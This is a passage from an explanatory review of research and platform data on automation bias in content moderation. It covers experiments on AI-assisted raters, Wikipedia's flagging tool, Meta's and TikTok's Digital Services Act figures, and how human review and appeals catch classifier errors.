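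*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) reports similar gains for text. When a language model highlighted relevant passages, human raters' precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Bad highlights could still have caused some errors that are not visible in these averages.

Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than crowd workers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Five of the nine that did used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdworking site, on tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The crowd workers in Beck and colleagues' emissions task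 had similarly little knowledge of the task and little stake in it.

Expertise does not reliably protect against automation bias, since the radiologists in Pesapane's experiment changed many correct ratings to match wrong ones. Moderators may also resemble crowd workers more than doctors do. The survey suggests that crowd workers put in less effort because they try to finish as many tasks as possible. Google's generalist reviewers also had productivity targets, while its experts did not.

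### Wrong explanations of hidden prejudice

In *BIASX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) had 454 Mechanical Turk workers judge 30 social media posts. Ten were easy, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless, such as a post that swears about the weather. Participants chose one of four labels for each post, from allowing it to blocking it for everyone.

One group saw no explanation. A second saw only which group of people the post targeted, if any. The other two groups also saw a sentence explaining what the post implied about those people, or why it was harmless. The language model GPT-3.5 wrote these sentences for one group, and the researchers wrote them for the other. The table shows how often each group chose the right label.

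| Explanation | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that look toxic | Easy posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Written by the researchers | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

The researchers' explanations helped on both kinds of hard post. GPT-3.5's explanations helped slightly with subtly toxic posts and hurt slightly with harmless ones, so overall accuracy was the same as with no explanation. Participants also took longer with GPT-3.5's explanations, about 15 seconds per post compared with about 11 without.

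The result was poor partly because GPT-3.5 correctly explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. One of the other four joked that in Alabama the dating site and the ancestry site are the same, which the model described as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8% of the participants who read that explanation recognised the post as toxic, compared with 55.4% of those who read none. A correct explanation could help. When GPT-3.5 correctly explained a comment that demeaned transgender people, 60.2% of participants recognised it as toxic, compared with 39.7% without an explanation.

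Zhang and colleagues picked these two posts as illustrations, so the typical effect is probably smaller. But the experiment had an unaided group, so the drop on the Alabama joke is fairly direct evidence that automation bias led people to leave up a post they would otherwise have acted on. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, and GPT-4 already got eight of the ten subtly toxic posts right.

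Suggestions can also affect which side a moderator favours. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 participants to judge real disputes between customers and merchants. Those who worked alone showed several biases towards the merchants, the more powerful party. Others saw suggestions they believed came from an AI, although the researchers had written them using real moderators' judgements. The suggestions reduced most of the biases but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers deliberately wrote good suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would handle bad ones.

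### Reporting illegal posts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and the reports have to explain why it is illegal, which is hard for most users. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested two kinds of AI help on 450 people living in Germany, using a form based on Facebook's. Participants looked through 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose which provision of German law each illegal post broke.

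A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one provision already highlighted, with a short reason for choosing it. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. For both groups with help, the AI was right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other. When it was wrong, the arguments shown to the third group were strongest for the wrong provision.

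| Help | Right provision when the AI was right | Right provision when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The arguments greatly improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. They may have reduced it somewhat when the AI was right, though that difference was small enough to be chance. If both measured differences are accurate, the arguments would improve accuracy overall if the AI were wrong more than about 14% of the time. They also slowed people down: when the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 without them.

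It isn't clear that the arguments caused the improvement, because the two versions also differed in whether the form had an answer already highlighted, and people tend to stick with defaults. Testing a version that highlighted one provision and still gave arguments for and against each provision would help separate the two explanations.

People were worst at rejecting plausible mistakes, such as a suggestion that a post was incitement to crime when it was incitement to hatred. They more easily rejected a law that had nothing to do with the post, and the arguments had less effect in those cases. A moderation classifier that makes believable mistakes could therefore do more harm than one that makes the same number of absurd mistakes, because reviewers would catch fewer of the believable ones.

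The researchers had also expected the arguments to reduce over-removal. They looked at the 102 participants whose wrong suggestion was a related but overly broad law, and counted how many chose a severe action such as removing the post or suspending the account. The rate was 91.7% with arguments and 81.5% with a single suggestion (p = 0.149), so there was no sign of a reduction. This is a questionable measure of over-removal, because the posts were illegal and removing them may have been right. The experiment is even weaker evidence about harmless posts, because the researchers excluded some participants for reporting them.

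The main accuracy tests compared only the two groups with help. Including the unaided group could have shown how much of the 54% error rate with a wrong suggestion was due to the suggestion. The researchers did compare all three groups on how well participants explained their reports and found no reliable differences, so someone can choose the right law more often without giving better reasons for it.

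### Giving the AI too little weight

The results so far fit the usual worry that people accept a machine's mistakes, but an experiment on fact-checking points the other way. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people in the US to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. About two thirds of the statements were true.

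Each statement appeared beside an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, which had no internet access and was a leading model when the experiment began in July 2024. The researchers had calibrated the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true.

Calibration gives a simple standard for judging the participants. If the AI's probability is x, someone who always goes with the more likely answer will be right with probability:

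Accuracy from following the AI = the larger of x and 1 − x

A participant who saw the estimate and combined it well with their own research should do at least this well. The researchers estimated participants' actual accuracy at each value of x.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy from following the AI | Accuracy of people who saw the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
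| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People added a lot when the AI was unsure. When it was fairly confident, giving a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy its answer. They gave it too little weight, as Meyer and Kuchar found people tend to do with good systems.

Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. This apparent complacency did little harm. The researchers estimate that seeing the AI's probability reduced the accuracy of people's own judgement by only about 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points on the small group of statements the AI rated very likely to be false. Participants still overruled the AI too often when it was confident.

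Overconfidence was the main cause. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. According to the researchers' model, removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists judged their own abilities well but discounted the AI.

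These results are easier to reconcile with automation bias than they first appear. Sekwenz and colleagues' participants chose the wrong provision for 54% of the posts on which a single suggestion was wrong, which looks like over-reliance, but they also did so for 13% of the posts on which the suggestion was right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people kept making errors at these rates, they would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who accepted every suggestion without reading the post.

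The same people can rely on a system too much when it is wrong and too little overall, so just making them more sceptical could backfire. The best remedy is to help them tell right outputs from wrong ones or, if that fails, to change which cases they see.

### Letting the AI decide the confident cases

Agarwal and colleagues tried changing which cases people see. They used the first results to design several ways of dividing the work, predicted how well each would do, and tested them on new participants. Each participant judged eight statements under every arrangement, with the arrangements in random order.

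| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of only three possible probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its help | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI helped people considerably, but people who decided every statement with its help did slightly worse than the AI alone. The best results came when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. This also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, because they no longer saw most of the statements. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements made almost no difference, which makes sense because an estimate near 50% contains little information.

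When moderators decide only the cases that the system classifies with low confidence, and nobody reviews the rest, they are neither approving every flag nor monitoring the system. They avoid the boredom of approving hundreds of correct flags, but nobody is there to catch the mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* describes a similar division of a moderation queue. A language model recognised 95.1% of the violations, which would let the platform decide 41.5% of the queue automatically and leave raters more time for borderline posts. The model would wrongly clear about five of every 100 violations, and no rater would see them.

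Better models reduce what people can add. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access. It classified 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. Sending the least certain 13.9% of statements to people would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, while letting people decide every statement with the model's help would lower it to 83.0%. Both predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 supposed errors that the researchers checked.

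Agarwal and colleagues counted both kinds of error equally and used politically neutral statements. A platform that considers wrong removals the worse error should require more confidence to remove a post automatically than to leave one up.

### Writing rules for when the model may act

Automating the confident cases works only if the model's confident judgments are accurate on the platform where it runs. For *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia and then ran it on comments from Reddit. Of the comments it called toxic with a score above 0.93 out of 1, only 58% were toxic. The researchers also tried a version of the model on a live Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to turn it off because it raised too many false flags.

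Their alternative, conditional delegation, lets people decide in advance where to trust the model. A moderator searches for a word, looks at how the model handles comments that contain it, and adds the word to a list if the results look good. The model may then act only on comments that contain a listed word and that it classifies as toxic. The word "you" works surprisingly well on Wikipedia, because although most comments that contain it are harmless, the model is good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary replies.

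The researchers tested this with 240 Mechanical Turk workers, half using the Wikipedia comments and half the Reddit ones. In each half, one group worked without AI and wrote simple keyword rules, like those Reddit moderators already use, that label a comment toxic if it contains a listed word. The other three groups wrote rules for the model and saw its predictions, and two of these groups also saw explanations of how the model made them.

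On both Wikipedia and Reddit, the model was right more often when it applied rules that people wrote than when it acted on everything it classified as toxic. Combining the model with people's rules also worked better than keyword rules without AI on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was much weaker. Explanations helped people write rules faster but did not make the rules better.

One kind of explanation, a list of the words that most often influenced the model, may have made participants' rules worse. On Reddit, participants who saw the list wrote rules that were less precise overall than the keyword rules people wrote without AI. The list included a common swear word that Reddit users often write in harmless comments, and 59% of these participants chose it. It was not among the ten most popular choices of people who worked without the model. This looks like automation bias in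 rule writing, where a single badly chosen rule can affect thousands of comments.

Conditional delegation does not solve the problem of misses either. The researchers mainly measured how often the model was right when it acted, and did not account for toxic comments that contained none of the listed words. Participants had to write at least ten rules and typically stopped soon after, so many toxic comments would have stayed up. Each participant also wrote rules only once, whereas on a real platform someone would have to keep checking whether the rules still worked as users changed how they wrote.

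## Records from platforms that moderate with automated flags

Platforms' records cover far more decisions than any experiment, but they rarely show what moderators would have done without a flag. Wikipedia's records are an exception because its flagging tool accidentally created something close to a randomised experiment.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) examines 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. Volunteers look through a list of recent edits and undo (revert) the bad ones. A tool called RCFilters, which each volunteer has to switch on, adds coloured flags to the list. A model scores every edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. Successively higher score thresholds trigger a yellow flag ("maybe damaging"), an orange one ("likely damaging") and a red one ("very likely damaging").

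A flagged edit stays up unless a volunteer reverts it, so the default is the same as when a person must approve each flag. Unlike an approver with a queue of flags, the volunteer can also see unflagged edits.

### What a flag adds

TeBlunthuis and colleagues used a method called regression discontinuity to estimate how flags affect reverts. They compared only edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a threshold, because flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones and comparing all of them would reveal little about the flag's effect. If the threshold is 0.60, an edit that scores 0.601 is almost the same as one that scores 0.599, but only the first gets a flag. The researchers allowed for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase and attributed any sudden jump at the threshold to the flag.

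It works if people can't adjust their edits to score just below the threshold and nothing else changes at that score. The first condition probably holds, but the second fails for the red flag in some language editions, where bots revert edits above that threshold.

The table shows the estimated share of edits that someone reverted within 48 hours, using the model's figures for English Wikipedia.

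| Author of the edit | Just below yellow | Just above yellow | Just below orange | Just above orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All editors | 6% | 17% | 25% | 47% |
| Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 44.5% |

The yellow flag tripled the chance of a revert and the orange flag nearly doubled it. The red flag raised it only from about 73% to 80%, since volunteers and bots were already reverting most of those edits.

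Yellow and orange flags had more effect on edits by registered users than on edits by people without an account. Volunteers tend to be suspicious of people who edit without an account, and the flags seem to have drawn their attention to bad edits by registered users. At the orange threshold, the gap between the two groups shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6.

Flags reduced some of these differences but widened the one between registered users with and without a profile page. The yellow flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a page, who are often new, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues could not establish why. Flags may replace some of the cues volunteers rely on and reinforce others.

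### Whether the extra reverts were mistakes

Flags can increase reverts without increasing automation bias, because volunteers can't read every edit and a flag may help them find damage they would otherwise have missed. If half of the edits near the orange threshold were damaging, volunteers could go from reverting 25% of them to 47% without undoing any good edits.

The jump also combines two changes in behaviour. Volunteers may revert more when they see a flag (compliance) and look less carefully when they don't (reliance). Separating the two would require comparing revert rates with those on Wikipedia before the tool existed. The researchers tried this, but the rates varied too much over time.

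Even so, the size of the jump is hard to justify for two almost identical edits. Volunteers see the colour of the flag but not the edit's score, so an edit just above the threshold for an orange flag looks as suspicious as a typical orange-flagged one. A volunteer who gave flags the right weight on average would still be too harsh on edits just above the threshold and too lenient on those just below it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that designers consider sorting edits by score instead, as Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, does.

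The researchers judged the quality of the reverts by how often a third person, neither the author nor the reverter, undid one. For unregistered authors, the share undone fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. It did not reliably change at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for people without profile pages. If volunteers had obeyed flags without reading the edits, the share should have risen, because the extra reverts would have removed many good edits.

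These figures imply 335 reverts per 1,000 edits by unregistered authors near the orange threshold without a flag, and 502 with one. Someone later undid about 10 of the 335 and about 14 of the 502. About 2.3% of the 167 extra reverts were therefore undone, compared with 3.1% of the reverts made without a flag.

This is evidence, but not proof, that the extra reverts were at least as good as the others. Someone has to notice a wrong revert and care enough to undo it, and a stranger's small correction can easily be removed without anyone objecting. The third person may also have seen the flag and given it too much weight, in which case automation bias would both cause the mistake and hide it. The change is also small, with a plausible range at the orange threshold from a fall of 0.55 percentage points to a rise of 0.27.

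### YouTube in 2020

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube gave up much of its human approval step. Normally, software found potentially harmful videos and people assessed them. With far fewer reviewers available, YouTube let the software remove many videos by itself rather than remove only what the reviewers could check. It did so knowing that some harmless videos would come down, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

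The table compares the first quarter of 2020 with the second, which was the first full quarter under the new arrangement. The removal totals come from MyJoyOnline and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), and the appeal totals come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March | April to June |
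|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | About 0.7% | 1.4% |

People appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second quarter. This increase is consistent with reviewers having previously stopped many false flags.

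However, these figures can't isolate the effect of approval because too much else changed. YouTube also lowered its accuracy standards for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. A lower threshold produces more false flags even when people review every one. YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes (formal penalties against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed, which gave creators less reason to appeal. It also assigned extra staff to appeals, and the pandemic probably changed what people uploaded.

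The first quarter is also a poor baseline. YouTube removed almost 9 million videos between April and June 2019, and its total for the same months of 2020 was only 27% higher.

YouTube reported that in a normal quarter, its reviewers cleared "millions" of videos that the software had flagged. If they cleared at least two million in a quarter with six million removals, they rejected at least 25% of the flags they saw. The reviewers were clearly not approving every flag, though these figures aren't enough to calculate a catch rate.

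### Automated removals in Europe

Large platforms now routinely do what YouTube did in an emergency. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to publish regular figures on their moderation. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automated. The automated share varies greatly by type of violation.

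| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated | Complaints that led Meta to restore the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |
| All, including other reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

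Spam accounts for nearly half of the total. Without it, the automated share falls to 66%. Meta automated only one in nine removals for violence and incitement, the category that would include a threat made as a joke between friends. The rest followed either a user's report or a flag that Meta's software had sent to a reviewer. Meta doesn't publish separate figures for the two, so its numbers can't show how often reviewers approve flags.

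TikTok automates even more of its moderation. It removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and about 104 million in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Automated systems made 94.1% of the 2026 removals without human review, while the number of moderators covering the EU had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

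### Reported error rates

The companies' accuracy figures are difficult to compare, even for the same platform. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy on 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025, without defining accuracy. For the second half, Global Dating Insights reports that later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated removals. The later total also included comments, and the two figures may measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok became less accurate. If the checks covered a random sample, TikTok's systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in the second half of the year.

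Meta reports that it later restored 4.1% of the content its automated systems acted on across Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2025. It calls this figure only an approximate guide to accuracy, because some restored content did break the rules and some mistakes remain uncorrected. Its separate rates for ordinary Facebook content in 24 EU languages are all higher, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 18.5% in German. The overall figure probably includes a lot of material that is easy to classify or has no identifiable language.

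The other measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts this at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted. That figure is low mainly because nearly all posts are harmless and stay up. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so 0.1% would be hundreds of millions.

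An average can also hide short failures. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### Why appeals do not give an error rate

More than a third of the people who complained about a removal on Facebook in the EU got their content back. The share of all removals that were wrong is probably lower, because people whose posts broke no rule have more reason to complain.

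Per 1,000 removals, Facebook received about 95 complaints and restored 33 items. Suppose Meta judged every complaint correctly. If everyone with a wrongly removed post complained, only those 33 removals were wrong, an error rate of 3.3%. If a third of them complained, about 100 removals were wrong, or 10%. In principle, the 905 removals that nobody complained about could all have been wrong too. The second case matches Meta's worldwide precision figure, although that covers a different period and region. (These ratios are approximate, since some complaints concern removals from earlier periods.)

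How often people complain also depends on the type of content. They complained about 18% of removals for violence and incitement but only 4% of removals for spam, perhaps because spammers find it easier to post again than to complain. The ease of complaining also matters. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes a preliminary finding that Meta's system for challenging its decisions does not meet the Act's requirements.

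When people complained about removals, Meta restored 55% of the posts removed for nudity and 16% of those removed for violence and incitement. The two categories differ in how hard the posts are to judge and in who complains, so the table of Facebook removals doesn't show that automated decisions are worse than human ones.

Not every reversal is an admission of error. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, ruled against platforms in more than three quarters of its decisions. But some users won only because the platform never sent the content for review, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals. That figure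 shows that many people benefit from complaining, but it does not give an error rate.

### People must supervise complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act allows platforms to automate the original removal. But Article 20 bars them from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires suitably qualified staff to supervise those decisions. It does not specify how much of each case a person has to read.

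Users who complain about moderation decisions in effect choose what the reviewer monitors. This helps with the main weakness of random monitoring, that reviewers see very few errors. If one Facebook removal in ten is wrong, a reviewer who checks removals at random will find a mistake in one of every ten, while a reviewer who handles complaints finds one in about every three. Complaints can also reveal violations that moderation missed. People who had reported posts complained to Facebook 1.9 million times when it left the posts up, and Meta then removed the content in about 10% of cases.

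Delays can also be short. Across Facebook and Instagram, half of the complaints from people whose content or accounts Meta had acted on received a decision within 0.9 hours. But this form of monitoring doesn't help people who never complain.

Meta also monitors its systems as a whole. Before launching a new system, it runs the system without letting it act, and people check what it would have done. Afterward, Meta audits random samples and tracks how many people appeal and how often they succeed. If the numbers look abnormal, engineers may investigate. This is the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues distinguish from correcting individual outputs, and it depends on someone acting on the warning.

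### A mistake in a matching bank

In one case, nobody acted on the warning in time. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and its software can automatically remove any new or existing post that matches one. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a cartoon of three police officers beating a person on the ground, which a user posted in September 2020 during protests over a police killing. The cartoon broke no rule, but it was in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta's software removed the user's post 16 months later, along with other copies.

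Meta blamed a human reviewer's mistake. It also told the Board, an independent body that reviews its decisions, that two reviewers normally have to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. Either the second check did not happen or it did not catch the mistake. It isn't known whether the reviewers were following an automated suggestion, so the original mistake may have had nothing to do with automation bias, although automation made it much more damaging by applying it repeatedly.

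People appealed 215 of the removals, and 210 of those appeals succeeded. In the case that reached the Board, Meta had upheld the removal on appeal for a different reason, which was also wrong. A rejected appeal therefore doesn't prove that a removal was correct.

The successful appeals restored individual posts but left the cartoon in the bank, where it could cause more removals. They also triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later Meta had still not reviewed the entry. Meta restored the remaining posts only after the Board took up the case.

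The usual warning against generalizing from appeals hardly applies here, because all of these posts contained the same image. Unless the captions mattered, a few successful appeals should have been enough to show that nearly every removal was wrong.

The Board asked Meta to recheck images with many successful appeals, to limit how long wrong entries stay in a bank, and to publish error rates for the banks. In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company promised to introduce the rechecks gradually. Some of its teams were already using what it calls an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends a group of images after a few successful appeals until someone reviews them. Meta declined to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one part of its system would be confusing without context.

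### Whose judgement counts as correct

All these error rates depend on who decides what counts as a mistake. Wikipedia's measure relies on other editors, while Meta and TikTok rely mostly on their own rules and reviewers. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter.

Barnoy used ten real comments from the news site AOL, chosen as examples of violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and doxxing (publishing someone's private information). An AI system run by OpenWeb, the company behind the comment section, had either published each comment and sent it to a professional moderator for checking, or held it for the moderator's approval. The moderator then made the final decision. Later, 863 registered users said whether they would leave each comment up.

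| | Moderator published | Moderator blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AI published, then sent for checking | 4 | 3 |
| AI held for approval | 1 | 2 |

The moderators blocked three of the seven comments that were already online, so they were willing to reverse the system's initial choice. But the AI only determined when a person would check each comment, so these decisions don't measure the moderators' resistance to automation bias. They also don't allow a fair comparison of approval with monitoring, since the AI presumably held back the comments it rated more suspicious.

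The AI published three comments that the moderators blocked. Most users would have left each of them up, including 78% for one doxxing comment. Users wanted to publish 66% of the time, while the moderators published half of the comments. Users agreed with the AI's initial choice in 65% of their decisions and with the moderators in 54%. Much of the agreement with the AI could have arisen by chance, because users and the AI both favoured publishing.

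The experiment used only ten comments, so it gives little evidence of how often these groups disagree in general. Users also saw the comments without the surrounding conversation, which might have changed their decisions. In 35% of the decisions to publish, users said the comment was toxic but not enough to justify removal. They saw the same problem as the moderators but had a higher threshold for acting on it. A company that judged these three removals by its own rules could record them as correct, even though most of its users would call them mistakes.

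## How far the findings carry over to content moderation

A pilot who accepts an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude has clearly made a mistake, but much of moderation involves decisions with no agreed right answer, as did many of the comments in Barnoy's experiment. Moderators also work faster than most participants in the earlier experiments, and the accuracy of the flags they see varies far more.

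### Cases without an agreed answer

Trained people often disagree about the same post, even when they apply the same written rule. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets from September 2022 as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy. Their agreement was 0.50 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one set of 423 tweets that at least one person called hateful, all three called only 103 of them hateful.

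Written rules help annotators agree, but they don't eliminate disagreement. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had removed. Their agreement was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinions.

Moderators also disagree with one another. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which Reddit moderators reviewed old comments. Pairs disagreed on 13% of comments in one study and 23% in the other, and the moderators' answers differed from the original decisions 26% to 28% of the time.

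Two annotators who labelled posts from the social network Bluesky for *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) agreed on every post in a set of safe posts, and most of their disagreements elsewhere concerned rudeness, intolerance or threats. A threat made as a joke between friends is an example of such content. In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, Feerst warns against confusing "a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem".

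The law usually doesn't settle the matter either. According to the European Commission, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms, not a legal ban. People can disagree even about how a platform's own rules apply. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers nearly 3,000 disputes in which its experts saw the content and judged whether the platform had followed its own policies. They disagreed with the platform in 59% of these disputes, including 35 of 77 removals for hate speech and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech. People chose which decisions to dispute, so these figures are not error rates.

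Error rates from cockpits and prescribing carry over less reliably to content moderation because careful moderators can disagree about the right decision. If two of them differ on a fifth of hard cases without a classifier, one who approves a "false" flag may simply read the rule differently, and one who rejects a flag has not necessarily corrected an error. Following the flag when a case could go either way can even be sensible, since it makes decisions more consistent, but it also means that the classifier's output determines how the policy is interpreted.

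Researchers can measure a flag's influence by comparing how often reviewers remove content with and without it, but whether the extra removals are mistakes depends on whose interpretation of the rule is correct.

### Flags that are usually wrong, and flags that are usually right

The automated aids in the experiments by Skitka and by Manzey and colleagues were usually right, and so are some moderation systems. According to Social Media Today, later checks confirmed 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025.

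Hate speech is very different. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and that about half of those were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best publicly available classifiers scored highest. Flagging that top 3.2% of 100,000 tweets would put 3,200 in the queue. About 145 of them would be hateful, so roughly 95% of the flags would be false.

A stricter threshold would make the queue more accurate but miss more hate. The language model GPT-5.1 also found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging many that weren't hateful. Newer models and platforms' private systems may do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the posts themselves. Many false flags were on tweets that were abusive but didn't attack a protected group, or that quoted hateful language.

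In a queue where most flags are wrong, the prevalence effect should reverse. Correct flags are now the rare item, so a reviewer who has rejected fifty flags in a row is more likely to reject a correct flag on a real attack than to approve a wrong flag on a harmless joke. The hospital prescribing alerts are a better guide to this kind of queue than the complacency experiments.

On Reddit, people who monitor a crude system sometimes overrule it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions from 24 Reddit forums. Bots there remove some comments at once, typically because of a keyword, and volunteer moderators can restore them. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics matched the letters "tren". About one case in seven was disputed. In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the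 final decision, nearly always restoring what the bot had removed.

So monitors do reverse automated removals, at least when the mistakes are frequent and obvious. This is evidence against the simple claim that people leave the default alone. But the records don't show what share of the bots' mistakes people caught. Each dispute involves at least two actions, so the published totals imply that people reversed at most about one in eight of the bots' actions. If more than that were wrong, some mistakes went uncorrected.

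Some wrong removals by bots may have gone unnoticed. The best language model that Alipour and colleagues tested matched the final decision less well in bot cases that nobody disputed than in those where people and bots disagreed (scores of 0.51 and 0.59 out of 1). Unnoticed wrong removals would produce this pattern, but so would correct removals made for reasons outside the text, such as a new account or a decision to take down a whole thread. The forums had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so other forums may differ.

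An approver can't correct a miss that never enters the queue. This finding carries over almost unchanged, because it depends on what reviewers can see and not on their psychology. Five months after posting, 80% of the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues identified were still online. The data can't show how many of them Twitter's systems had never flagged and how many a reviewer had cleared. In either case, catching every false flag would not have removed them.

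### Speed, targets and the effort of disagreeing

For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 content moderators in India. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or 19 seconds each without a break. Tonneau and colleagues cite an older figure of 600 to 800 items a day, which allows 36 to 48 seconds each in a shift of the same length.

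At either pace, moderation resembles the experiments in which people judged drone images or toxic posts in 10 to 15 seconds. The remedy that Sekwenz and colleagues tested, showing people arguments for and against each law, fits moderation less well because people who saw the arguments took about four minutes per decision. At that speed a moderator would get through about 120 items in a shift, so the remedy suits appeals or a small set of difficult cases better than an ordinary queue.

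The interviews also provide the most direct evidence that moderators follow flags without weighing them. In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), a summary of their research, Chatterjee and colleagues describe watching a moderator delete highlighted words without considering the context. But a supervisor had told her to make sure "none of the highlighted yellow words remained", so she was following instructions rather than showing automation bias. Training her to doubt the software would achieve little if her supervisor still expected her to delete every highlighted word.

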